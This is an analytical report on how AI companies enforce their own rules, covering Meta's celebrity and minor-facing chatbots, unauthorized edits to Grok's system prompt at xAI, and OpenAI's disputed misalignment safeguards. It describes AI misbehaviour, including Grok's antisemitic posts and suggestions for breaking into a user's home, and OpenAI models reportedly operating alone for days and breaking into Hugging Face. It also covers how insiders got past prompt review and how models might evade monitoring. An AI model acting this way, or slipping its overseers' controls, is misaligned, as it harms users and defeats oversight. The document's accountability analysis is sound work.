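Earlier that month, Reuters had reported the death of a 76-year-old New Jersey man with cognitive problems. A Meta chatbot had asked him to come and see it in New York, and he had a fatal fall during the journey. The chatbot was a variant of a persona Meta developed with the influencer Kendall Jenner, and as far as anyone has reported, the product leader had no part in it. The man's death shows that a chatbot's invitation can lead someone to try to meet it, though it isn't evidence about parody labels.

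Celebrities face a different danger, which a parody label does even less to reduce. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, told Reuters that stars already have trouble with stalkers and that users may form romantic attachments to a bot that looks and talks like a real person. A fan who knows the bot is a parody can still become fixated on the woman it depicts.

Under Meta's own content standards, a disclaimer could make some harmful content acceptable, but not a sexualized picture of a real woman. According to Global News, the assistant could write a false article claiming that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, provided that it added a statement that the claim was untrue. But it was supposed to reject some requests for sexual images of Taylor Swift outright, and the suggested response to a request for a topless picture was an image of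 her "holding an enormous fish". Under the parody carve-out, however, a disclaimer could make a sexualized conversation with a Swift chatbot acceptable.

The carve-out may also be wider than the law allows. Mark Lemley, a Stanford University law professor who studies generative AI and intellectual property, told Reuters that California bars people from appropriating a name or likeness "for commercial advantage". The law makes exceptions for using the material to create something entirely new, but Lemley said, "That doesn't seem to be true here", because the bots simply used the stars' images. This is his opinion, not a court ruling, and other states have their own laws. Still, his doubt seems well founded, because parody normally comments on its target, and a Taylor Swift bot's offer to write a love story with the user doesn't appear to comment on her.

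### Ten million interactions as a product test

Stone said the employee created her bots as part of product testing. This explanation is a version of the testing exemption, and the way AI Studio worked gives some reason to doubt it.

According to the handbook, anyone building a character could test it in a chat window on the same screen. The maker then chose an audience: "Only Me", "Close Friends" or "Everyone". An "Only Me" character did not need to be published. If the maker chose "Everyone" and published, the character went into a review queue, and Meta notified the maker when it went live. Testing a character privately was therefore easier than releasing it to the public, which took several deliberate steps. However, the handbook dates from July 2024, and Reuters did not say which tool the product leader had used, so staff may have had a different one.

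Stone's account could still be true. A product team may want to know which characters strangers find and keep talking to, and the maker can't learn that by testing the bots alone. But for the people using the bots, such a test is the same as a launch. In the Reuters account, Stone pointed to no written exemption for tests, no cap on the number of users and no end date. The bots came down when a reporter began using them, which is unusual timing for the end of a planned test.

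Meta had given a similar explanation before. In January 2025, after users objected to public accounts run by AI characters, a spokeswoman told CNN that the accounts were "part of an early experiment" (Fortune, 2025). Meta may run many experiments on the public, and if it does, calling something a test doesn't show whether the ordinary rules should apply to it.

A harder question for Meta is whether the product leader's chatbots went through its review queue. If they did, reviewers approved two Taylor Swift bots within months of the company deleting others as violations. Any breach would then look like an approved deviation, assuming the reviewers had the authority to allow it. If they did not, an insider was able to bypass a review that the public could not. Meta would need to give reviewers better instructions in the first case and stop staff from bypassing review in the second. In either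 case, a second review triggered by a bot's growing audience might have caught the problem.

### When the rule itself was at fault

Meta was already in trouble over its chatbots when the celebrity story appeared. On 14 August 2025, Horwitz revealed Meta's internal rules for chatbots, the "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", in *Meta let chatbots engage in inappropriate conversations with minors, Reuters reports* (Horwitz, 2025). One clause allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual".

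Staff could cause harm while following that rule. Legal, public policy and engineering staff approved it, though a company would normally rely on them to block such a rule. Stricter enforcement would have made matters worse by holding more staff to a bad standard.

A drafting mistake seems unlikely to explain the passages Stone called erroneous. The standards gave worked examples of acceptable remarks to children and drew a line at describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, so someone had thought about where the limit should be. Senator Edward Markey wrote in his letter to Meta that the standards repeatedly used hypothetical examples involving children, even though the company purportedly bars them from its platforms. The reviewers may have approved more than 200 pages without reading each one, or they may have read the passages and thought them acceptable. The published evidence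 doesn't distinguish between these very different failures.

The document also stated that its standards did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" responses. That caveat is reasonable in a manual for deciding which outputs are bad enough to prohibit, but it also means that people building the product used a list of what the company would tolerate as working guidance.

Evelyn Douek, who teaches at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that letting users post troubling content is different from producing it. Her distinction applies to the celebrity bots too. Social media companies wrote many of their rules for material that users upload. A parody exception makes sense for that material because it protects a comedian's fake account from removal, but it protects the company when an employee has set up the company's own model to speak as a celebrity.

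### How well the four explanations fit

Weak enforcement is the best-supported explanation. Stone admitted that enforcement had failed for the lingerie pictures, and unlabelled bots stayed online even though they plainly broke the impersonation rule. Meta had warning from NBC's findings at the start of the year that celebrity characters were getting past its reviewers. It also had its own test results, which came out in a lawsuit brought by the state of New Mexico. According to *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*, a report dated 6 June 2025 gave the product's failure rate as 66.8% in tests on child sexual exploitation and 54.8% in tests on suicide and self-harm. These results show that Meta knew its safeguards were unreliable more than two months before Reuters published, though not how often ordinary chats went wrong, because testers choose prompts that are likely to cause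 trouble.

Weak enforcement explains the product leader's own bots less well. Someone who breaks a rule because she expects not to be caught would normally try to hide it. Her characters were open to the public, and according to the handbook, AI Studio attributes each character to its creator's Instagram profile. If hers were attributed this way, she wasn't hiding her role. It seems more likely that she thought the bots were allowed, or that she worked among people who had stopped seeing a problem with them.

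The parody carve-out explains her Swift bots well. They were already labelled as parody when Reuters tested them, so Meta didn't invent the label in response to a reporter. The carve-out is also the kind of ready-made excuse that Sykes and Matza's theory predicts, and later experiments test whether such excuses make people more willing to break rules. But Stone's wording suggests that the company applied the labels. If so, they may reflect a reviewer's decision and not how she justified the bots to herself. The carve-out also can't explain the dominatrix or the "Roman Empire Simulator", which didn't need it because they imitated no real person.

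Meta needed to close the carve-out and then check that people followed the rule. Closing the carve-out alone would not have been enough, because AI Studio had a flat ban on impersonating living people in early 2025 and someone got around it by leaving the "t" off "Swift". Better enforcement alone would also have failed, since a diligent reviewer applying the rule as Stone described it would have left the labeled Swift bots up.

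Some evidence suggests that ambiguous wording played a part. Nobody outside Meta knows what "direct" adds to "impersonation", and the AI Studio policy conflicts with Stone's account of the rules, so employees may well have been unsure which text applied to them. Confusion is a weaker explanation for someone who led product work in the division responsible, because she could presumably have asked, though it is unknown whether she did.

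Meta wanted AI characters on its platforms. It launched ones based on Snoop Dogg and Tom Brady in 2023, as Sternlicht (2023) reported, and around the start of 2025 a vice president for generative AI described plans for AI products with their own bios and profile pictures. In March 2025, Meta's head of generative AI safety, Ella Irwin, told a conference that safety guardrails across the industry had been an "overcorrection", though she added that the alternative was not "a free-for-all", according to 404 Media. Staff who heard this could reasonably conclude that the company would be more tolerant of a risqué chatbot than a dull one.

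Documents from the New Mexico lawsuit suggest that the pressure came from senior leaders. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that safety staff warned in internal documents that AI companions were capable of sexual interactions, and that Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to the companions. In a message quoted in Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for controls to let parents turn the feature off, but that the leaders of the generative AI group resisted.

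The state chose these documents to support its case, and they contain messages from several employees but none from Zuckerberg, as even The Western Journal's hostile account acknowledges. Engadget also reported that he opposed "explicit" conversations with minors. The dispute was about children's access, not celebrities, so the documents are some evidence of the priorities of the division where the product leader worked, but no evidence about her. No bonus, target or deadline connected with her bots has come to light, and her motive remains unknown.

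### What Meta has changed, and the lawsuits

Most of the changes Meta has announced protect teenagers. It removed the passages on romantic roleplay with children from its content standards. But Stone said it had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged, and the company declined to release the new text. By the start of September 2025, Meta was adding what it called "more guardrails as an extra precaution" for teenagers, according to PC Gamer. That October, *Meta Adds Teen-Safety Controls Following “Flirty” AI Chatbot Scandal* (botbeat, 2025) reported new moderation rules for AI Studio, parental controls and content limits modeled on the PG-13 film rating. In January 2026, Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters altogether.

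The pause is the strongest of these measures because it doesn't depend on a filter recognizing a bad conversation. But it protects neither Taylor Swift nor adults who talk to a chatbot impersonating her. Meta doesn't appear to have announced a narrower parody exception or rules for what its employees may publish as a test.

In response to the content standards, the US Senate quickly opened an investigation, and 44 attorneys general warned Meta and other AI companies not to sexualize children. The largest legal settlement since then ended litigation that states began in 2023, before AI Studio existed. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $17.1 billion to end claims by 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. The states had accused the company of designing its platforms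 to addict children and of collecting data on those under 13 without their parents' consent, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026).

One of the settlement's terms could still serve as a model for policing chatbots. The California Attorney General announced that an independent auditor would oversee Meta's compliance if the court approves the deal. Meta would then no longer be the only judge of whether it kept its promises, as it had been with the celebrity bots. The company admitted no wrongdoing, and private individuals can still sue, according to Social Media Victims Law Center's *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Settlement With State Attorneys General*. AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) puts the possible total at about $18 billion, including a separate agreement with Texas.

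New Mexico and Florida stayed out of the settlement, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*. New Mexico, whose lawsuit brought the chatbot documents to light, had already beaten Meta at trial, and EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, put the resulting August 2026 judgment at nearly $1 billion. The state's complaint was about sexual material and propositions reaching children across Facebook and Instagram, so the judgment is a poor guide to what Meta might have owed for the chatbots alone.

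The celebrities have a separate claim under the state publicity laws that Lemley described. A spokesman for the actor Anne Hathaway told Reuters in 2025 that she knew about the intimate images and was considering her response. By early December 2026, neither she nor any of the other stars appeared to have sued Meta over the bots.

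## Case report: unauthorized changes to Grok's instructions at xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said twice in 2025 that somebody had changed the instructions of its chatbot, Grok, without permission. Both statements came after Grok gave strange political answers. Grok replies publicly on X, Musk's social network, when users tag it in a post, so the effects of both changes are well documented. Almost everything known about who made the changes, and why, comes from xAI.

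### How one edit reaches every user

A system prompt, also called a system message, is the set of standing instructions that come before a user's question. The software joins the two, and the model replies to the combined text. Every user's question follows the same instructions, so a new line in the prompt can affect every later reply. Adding a line doesn't require retraining or changing the model itself, and deleting the line undoes the change.

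The line is also there when it is irrelevant to the question. If an engineer added "Always mention the weather" to the prompt, an answer about income tax might include a forecast. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, as saying that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond".

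Editing a system prompt takes much less work than other ways of changing a model. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's chatbot that was obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge. To make it, researchers first had to find the parts of the network that represented the bridge and then amplify them. An insider who edits a system prompt needs only permission to change a few lines of text, or a way to bypass the people who grant it.

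### February 2025: an instruction to ignore certain sources

In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, users asked it who spread the most disinformation on X. The reasoning Grok displayed included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The instruction didn't fully work, as one answer still called Musk a "notable contender", according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025).

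Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder and its head of engineering, confirmed that the instruction was real. He said a former OpenAI employee who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had added it without asking anyone. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out. "Elon was not involved at any point", Babuschkin wrote in a post quoted in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025). He added that the system was "working as it should" because xAI let users see the prompt.

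Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change, eWeek reported. This makes the episode look less like the work of one person, since the employee may have followed the normal procedure if the edit went through review, and the reviewers failed to stop it. Babuschkin gave a sympathetic motive, saying the employee had seen negative posts on X and "thought it would help".

### 14 May 2025: "white genocide"

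According to xAI, someone made an unauthorized change to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. For several hours that day, the bot answered unrelated questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. Users had asked about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match and how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. There is no evidence that South Africa has organized or sponsored killings of white farmers.

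xAI responded late the next day. It said the change had directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic" and had violated the company's "internal policies and core values". It also said, in a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), that its code review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". Because the policies were internal, outsiders have to take xAI's word that the edit was a breach.

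The company said it had investigated thoroughly, but it published no findings. It didn't name the person, say what had happened to them or explain how they got past the review. One of Grok's replies to a user included a purported copy of the new instruction, but chatbots often invent such text, so the copy is poor evidence.

xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It would add checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review". And it would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

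### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

Less than two months after xAI introduced, or at least promised, these remedies, Grok failed much more seriously. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed the published prompt, telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Fortune (2025) noted that the prompt required Grok to substantiate such claims. Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly".

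On 8 July the bot praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and gave detailed suggestions for breaking into an X user's home and assaulting him. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI removed the "politically incorrect" instruction that day. The company later blamed the bot's behavior instead on a code update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, which it said had accidentally restored old instructions. These included a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and a direction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to answer hateful posts with more hate.

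xAI said it had identified these lines through ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions and checking how the replies change. The timing gives its account some support, because the worst posts came after the code update and not as soon as xAI published the new prompt. But the old instruction and the new one both encouraged Grok to offend, so the new one may have made things worse.

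xAI did not call this change unauthorized. Its head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told members of Congress in August that it was an "unintended update" and "a bug, plain and simple", according to Jewish Insider. On that account, someone had permission to update the code and didn't realize what the update would do.

### How the three remedies held up

xAI has largely kept its promise to publish the prompts. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that the company regularly released them in full, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their most advanced systems. The published history has also been useful. Reporters at the New York Times gave old versions of the prompt to Grok and compared its answers to 41 political questions, which let them trace how xAI's edits had changed its politics.

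But the public record was incomplete. xAI had blamed the July posts on a line about offending people. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reported that this line did not appear in the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating that history by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it went live.

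A company can also change a chatbot's answers without changing its prompt. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suspected that xAI had retrained the model or adjusted its outputs, neither of which would be visible in a published prompt.

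Much less is known about the promised review. On 21 July 2025, a bipartisan group of senators and representatives asked xAI what checks it had introduced after May, in a letter that Senator Hickenlooper's office released as *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). Lim's letter, which answered a different group of lawmakers, described new tests before release, but the steps that Jewish Insider listed from it include no rule about who must approve a prompt change. xAI doesn't appear to have blamed an unauthorized edit for any failure since May 2025, which could mean either that the review works or that nobody has tried to make such an edit.

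DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, describe a review lapsing without outsiders knowing at Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia. This is a reason to want more than the company's assurance about its system prompt review, though it isn't evidence that the prompt review has stopped, because reviewing an encyclopedia is a different job.

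xAI's promised monitoring did badly in its first public test. According to the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), staff noticed the bad posts on the morning of 8 July, and the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot. The update had gone live at 11 p.m. the night before, so the bot was disabled at about 3 p.m., at least three hours after staff noticed the posts. The lawmakers wrote that the bot had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. A monitoring team could have limited the damage by switching the bot off first and investigating afterwards.

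Monitoring did not prevent a larger failure the following winter, when people used Grok to digitally undress women and others in photographs. The New York Times (2026) reported estimates that the chatbot had posted millions of sexualized images to X in days. xAI pledged to improve, but that June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that had found explicit material still on the platform. Someone at xAI had very probably noticed the images, since they were the subject of a worldwide scandal, but monitoring helps only if someone with the authority to act does so.

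### Changes that the company wanted

Mandatory review is meant to stop edits the company doesn't want, so it could not have stopped the "politically incorrect" instruction, which xAI added deliberately. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the company restored a version of the instruction on 15 July, a week after the Hitler posts.

Some authorized edits followed complaints from Musk. Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts one case. A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his preoccupations. The New York Times found that by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of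 the 41 questions.

A two-person rule, which requires a second person to approve each change, would do little to stop edits like these. The second person also works for Musk, and would have to refuse a change he had publicly promised. Musk also worked on the prompt himself. After the July posts, he wrote that he had "spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025).

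A second engineer reviewing the accidental code update might not have noticed that it would reactivate old instructions. Testing the updated bot on a few hundred hostile posts would have been more likely to reveal the problem, so the pre-release tests Lim described suit this failure better than the review xAI promised in May.

Some failures did not involve a change to Grok's instructions. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said and tried to match it. xAI responded by adding an instruction that answers must not stem from the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. Willison (2025) found this instruction in the published prompts.

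### A rogue employee or a willing company

xAI's explanation for the February and May edits is that individuals acted without permission. Critics have suspected that the edits reflected what the company's leaders wanted.

Both edits suited Musk, since the first protected him from an embarrassing answer and the second promoted a claim he had often made himself. He posted more claims about the persecution of white South Africans the day after Grok's outburst, according to Platformer. The Decoder doubted that so many "coincidences" had an innocent explanation, and pointed out that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed softer even after xAI removed the February instruction. The suspicion is also more reasonable because xAI later changed the prompt openly to bring Grok closer to Musk's politics.

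The May edit was a very clumsy way to promote a political view. It made Grok bring up South Africa in replies about baseball, so it was widely noticed and mocked. A leader who wanted the change could have had engineers write and test a subtler instruction. This is evidence against a planned campaign, but not against a powerful person acting on impulse at 3:15 in the morning. Grok's frequent disagreement with Musk also doesn't show that he didn't interfere with it. About a third of its answers in the New York Times tests had moved to the left, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), but that may only mean that prompts are an unreliable way to control a model's politics.

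The two accounts can also both be true. An employee may add an instruction without being told to because they think the boss will like it. This fits well with Babuschkin's description of the February edit, in which the employee saw criticism of Musk and wanted to help. Gill would call this pro-social rule breaking. Leaders who complain in public about a chatbot's answers can encourage such edits without asking for them.

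If a leader asked for the May edit, xAI's description of it is wrong. If review was compulsory for everyone, the edit would be an approved deviation. If that leader had the right to skip review, it would not be a breach. xAI could settle much of this by publishing any messages about the edit from the night before and the record of the change, which should identify the account that made it and anyone who approved it. Without those records, the February account is plausible, but the May account remains an assertion by xAI, which has the most to lose.

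### What the case shows about weak enforcement

xAI had a rule that someone should review prompt changes, and it failed to stop a bad edit twice in three months. That is good evidence of weak enforcement, and it comes from the company's own admissions. The February failure was also a warning. Babuschkin blamed the employee's grasp of company culture and said the system was working, and the reports of his replies mention no change to the review. By May, somebody could still get around it.

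More severe punishment might not have helped, because the employee who made the February edit apparently expected colleagues to welcome it and so would not have been weighing the penalty. A release gate that blocks unreviewed edits works whatever the person's motive, but it works less well if whoever runs the company can order staff to bypass it.

Enforcement also depends on staff feeling able to report problems. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported a lawsuit by Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer. Kim alleges that the company fired him in September 2025 after he repeatedly complained that it was neglecting safety, and shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leaders. His allegations concern Grok's safety in general, not the two edits. If they are true, other employees had a good reason to keep quiet about a colleague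 who skipped review.

The absence of known unauthorized edits since May 2025 is weaker evidence that xAI's remedies worked than it seems. Grok launched in November 2023, and xAI acknowledged two such edits in the first 18 months. A similar period has passed since. If xAI had changed nothing, and these edits happened independently and at a steady rate, the second period should have contained about two, and the chance of seeing none would be e⁻², or roughly 14%.

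Other things changed at the same time. xAI replaced the model, the public began reading its prompts, and employees had seen how much trouble one line could cause. The company also decides which changes to call unauthorized. Records of edits that the new review blocked would be much better evidence, because they would show that people still tried to make unapproved changes and that the review stopped them.

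## What the documents show: vague wording, disputed readings and missed promises

Safety frameworks are public, unlike the internal policies that xAI cited over Grok, so anyone can compare what a company promised with what it later published about a release. Watchdog groups and academics have started to do this, and their most detailed argument so far is about one requirement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

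### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code and the first that the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. Within days the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing it without some of the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework requires for a High rating. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

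These safeguards protect against misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. A misaligned model that is good at hacking might escape from the computers it runs on or sabotage research. It could do this while OpenAI's own staff were using it, so the requirement concerns use inside the company, not sales to customers.

The disputed wording is in one row of a table that OpenAI uses to match dangerous capabilities to harms and safeguards. The harms column has two paragraphs. One is about attackers who could launch more cyberattacks. The other is about models that could get past OpenAI's own monitoring, and it opens with "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The safeguards column includes "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project thinks a High rating is enough to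 trigger that requirement, while OpenAI thinks the autonomy condition in the harms column also applies to it.

The layout favors the Midas Project's reading. The safeguards column already limits protections against misuse to external deployment and protections against misalignment to large-scale internal deployment. The drafters could have added a condition about autonomy in the same place.

OpenAI's reading also makes other parts of the framework nearly redundant. An appendix lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments a team can use to show that its misalignment safeguards are good enough. A team would hardly need that argument if the requirement never applied to models without autonomy. A separate table suggests a misalignment report for any model with long-range autonomy and a High rating in any tracked area, including biology. The cybersecurity requirement would add very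 little to that suggestion if it also depended on autonomy.

The best argument for OpenAI is based on the purpose of the safeguards. Under the framework, staff are supposed to work out how a harm could happen and then choose safeguards against it. Misalignment safeguards would prevent only one harm in the row, the one that involves autonomy. The appendix also introduces these safeguards as a response to models "able to autonomously execute a severe harm", which does not describe a model that needs constant direction.

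Zach Stein-Perlman, an outsider who follows AI companies' safety policies, had noticed the problem ten months earlier, in April 2025. He wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that a High cybersecurity rating would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards, and that the framework was "unclear" about the role of autonomy. He also called OpenAI "very untrustworthy on AI safety", so he was not making excuses for it. After the release, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project's reading fits the words better, but Stein-Perlman's uncertainty is good evidence that the wording was ambiguous.

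The way OpenAI resolved the ambiguity is harder to defend. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company had promised "clearer operational guidance". It then announced the narrower meaning in the system card, the safety report published with the model that this meaning excused. OpenAI wrote there that it had "recently realized" the problem and would fix the wording in a later version of the framework. The interpretation looks convenient because it first appeared when OpenAI needed it for a launch. However, no earlier model had received a High rating in cybersecurity, so the company had never had to settle the question.

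### A rule that depends on a missing test

The two readings differ less in practice than they seem to, because both require a good measurement of the model's autonomy. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI had to demonstrate adequate protection, and could have done so by proving that the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI's own reading required it to know whether the model had autonomy before it could tell whether the rule applied. But OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no "robust evaluations" for long-range autonomy. It relied instead on its experts' judgment and on substitutes such as a public test of command-line tasks.

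The framework sets a high bar for long-range autonomy. The model must be able to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough to complete something like a serious cyberattack, and to trick people if necessary. Some results in the system card suggest GPT-5.3-Codex was getting close to that bar. It completed 80% of the simulated network attacks, up from 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and US government testers saw it make new discoveries after tens of hours of work. But it solved none of the challenges in a harder test by the security company Irregular, and in other tests it sometimes gave up or asked for hints against instructions.

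OpenAI assumed that the model was High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule this out, although it had no definitive evidence that it was. It also had no definitive evidence about the model's autonomy, but there it assumed that the model lacked it. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about both, it would have needed the safeguards on either reading.

OpenAI did have a partial substitute. For five months it had been monitoring how its internally deployed models behaved, and it said the results suggested a low tendency toward misalignment. But the monitoring examined activity only after the fact, and OpenAI acknowledged that it would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report". OpenAI probably committed a breach under the Midas Project's reading, but nobody can say with confidence whether it did under OpenAI's own.

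No regulator or court appears to have decided the matter. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but the state's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The argument resumed in July 2026, after OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and critics asked whether the models had reached the framework's top level, "Critical". In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, who pointed out that these models had worked alone for days and asked "where are the safeguards now". These were later models, so the incident doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, but it does make the February defense very difficult to reuse.

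In November California sued OpenAI over the July incident. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of failing to follow its own internal policies. But its caption cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, so the court may never rule on what the disputed row means.

### What the framework obliges anyone to do

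The dispute rests on the assumption that "require" creates a binding obligation. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) had already questioned this in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They used affordance theory, which studies what objects allow or push people to do. For example, a speed bump discourages fast driving, while a locked gate prevents entry. They applied the theory to the framework's clauses, grading how strongly each one binds the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. A clause that "allows" an action leaves it optional, one that "requests" it can be ignored, and one that "demands" it makes it unavoidable.

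Coggins and colleagues also compared the risks that OpenAI tracks with an MIT catalogue that sorts more than 1,600 AI risks into 24 categories. OpenAI's framework requests evaluations in three of the categories, and only for some of the risks in each. It requests research in another three and leaves the other 18 optional. They found no clause that demands anything, and the chief executive controls both the resources and the final decision, so they conclude that the framework guarantees no safety measures.

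That conclusion results partly from the method. They reason that the framework cannot demand action because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but by the same reasoning a criminal code cannot demand anything either. They also claim that the framework "encourages" OpenAI to release models with "Medium" capabilities, but it only dropped that level, which permits such releases without urging them. They question the board's independence on the grounds that the chief executive, Sam Altman, helps lead its safety committee, but they relied on a May 2024 announcement, and he left the committee that September.

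Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one company's framework, looked at only three decision-makers and did not examine how the document interacts with regulation. Regulation became more relevant a few months later, when SB 53 took effect. But a law that makes a company follow its own text also gives legal force to the discretion in that text. The most persuasive part of their analysis concerns this discretion. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, OpenAI's leaders could have agreed with the Midas Project about what the row meant and still had the final say on whether existing safeguards were enough.

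### Counting kept and missed promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the broadest count of how often AI companies keep their word. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, they scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the White House obtained from 2023 onward, using only the companies' public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half.

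The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%. Those 11 companies had published nothing that earned a point, but this doesn't show that their weights were unprotected. Some may have kept quiet about good security to avoid helping attackers.

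Scores like these depend heavily on how the scorer treats missing evidence. Suppose the greetings company has made ten promises, and public evidence shows that it kept four and broke one, with nothing on the other five. If the scorer counts those five as failures, the company scores 40%. If the scorer leaves them out, it scores four out of five, or 80%. The true figure could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. There is a good case for counting missing evidence as failure, because it gives companies a reason to disclose more, but the resulting score measures disclosure as much as conduct.

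A company's silence is much stronger evidence of a broken promise when the promise was to publish something. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the safety report it had promised for significant new models. It published a short model card about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. A scorer who recorded a broken promise in early April would have recorded a kept one in May, so an audit should record the delay as well as the result.

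Google explained that the release was "experimental". This testing exemption is no more convincing here than it was for Meta's chatbots, because the public could already use the model. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a transparency promise it had made at an AI summit in Seoul the year before. Whether they were right depends on whether an experimental release counts as a release, and a well-drafted promise would have made that clear.

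In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model in four areas, including loss of human control, and assigning a risk tier from one to three in each. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, a September 2026 audit by the Midas Project checked the system cards for the next three major releases and found none of the 12 ratings that should have been there.

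OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the "foundation" of its approach, and said the newer document explained how its practices fit regulatory requirements. OpenAI writes in the newer document that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices. The older one has no category for loss of control, so its results can't replace the missing rating.

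OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, so their absence from the system cards proves a breach only if OpenAI also had to publish them. The Midas Project argues that it did. Ambiguous wording is a weaker excuse here than in February, because OpenAI wrote the scheme only a few weeks before the first of the three releases, when the earlier dispute had already shown how closely outsiders would read it.

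### Anthropic's lapses and its rewritten policy

Most of the evidence against Anthropic came from its own disclosures. Besides the evaluations it finished three days late and the test tasks it replaced, Anthropic admitted in its October 2024 review that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step. That lapse matters more than the missed deadline because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic judged that none of the lapses posed more than minimal risk.

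Outsiders would probably never have learned about the three days if Anthropic hadn't reported them. Comparing companies by their number of known lapses makes a company that reports its own small failures look worse than one that reports nothing. But Anthropic chose what to look for and judged how serious it was, so while its disclosures are good evidence that lapses happened, they are poor evidence that there were no others.

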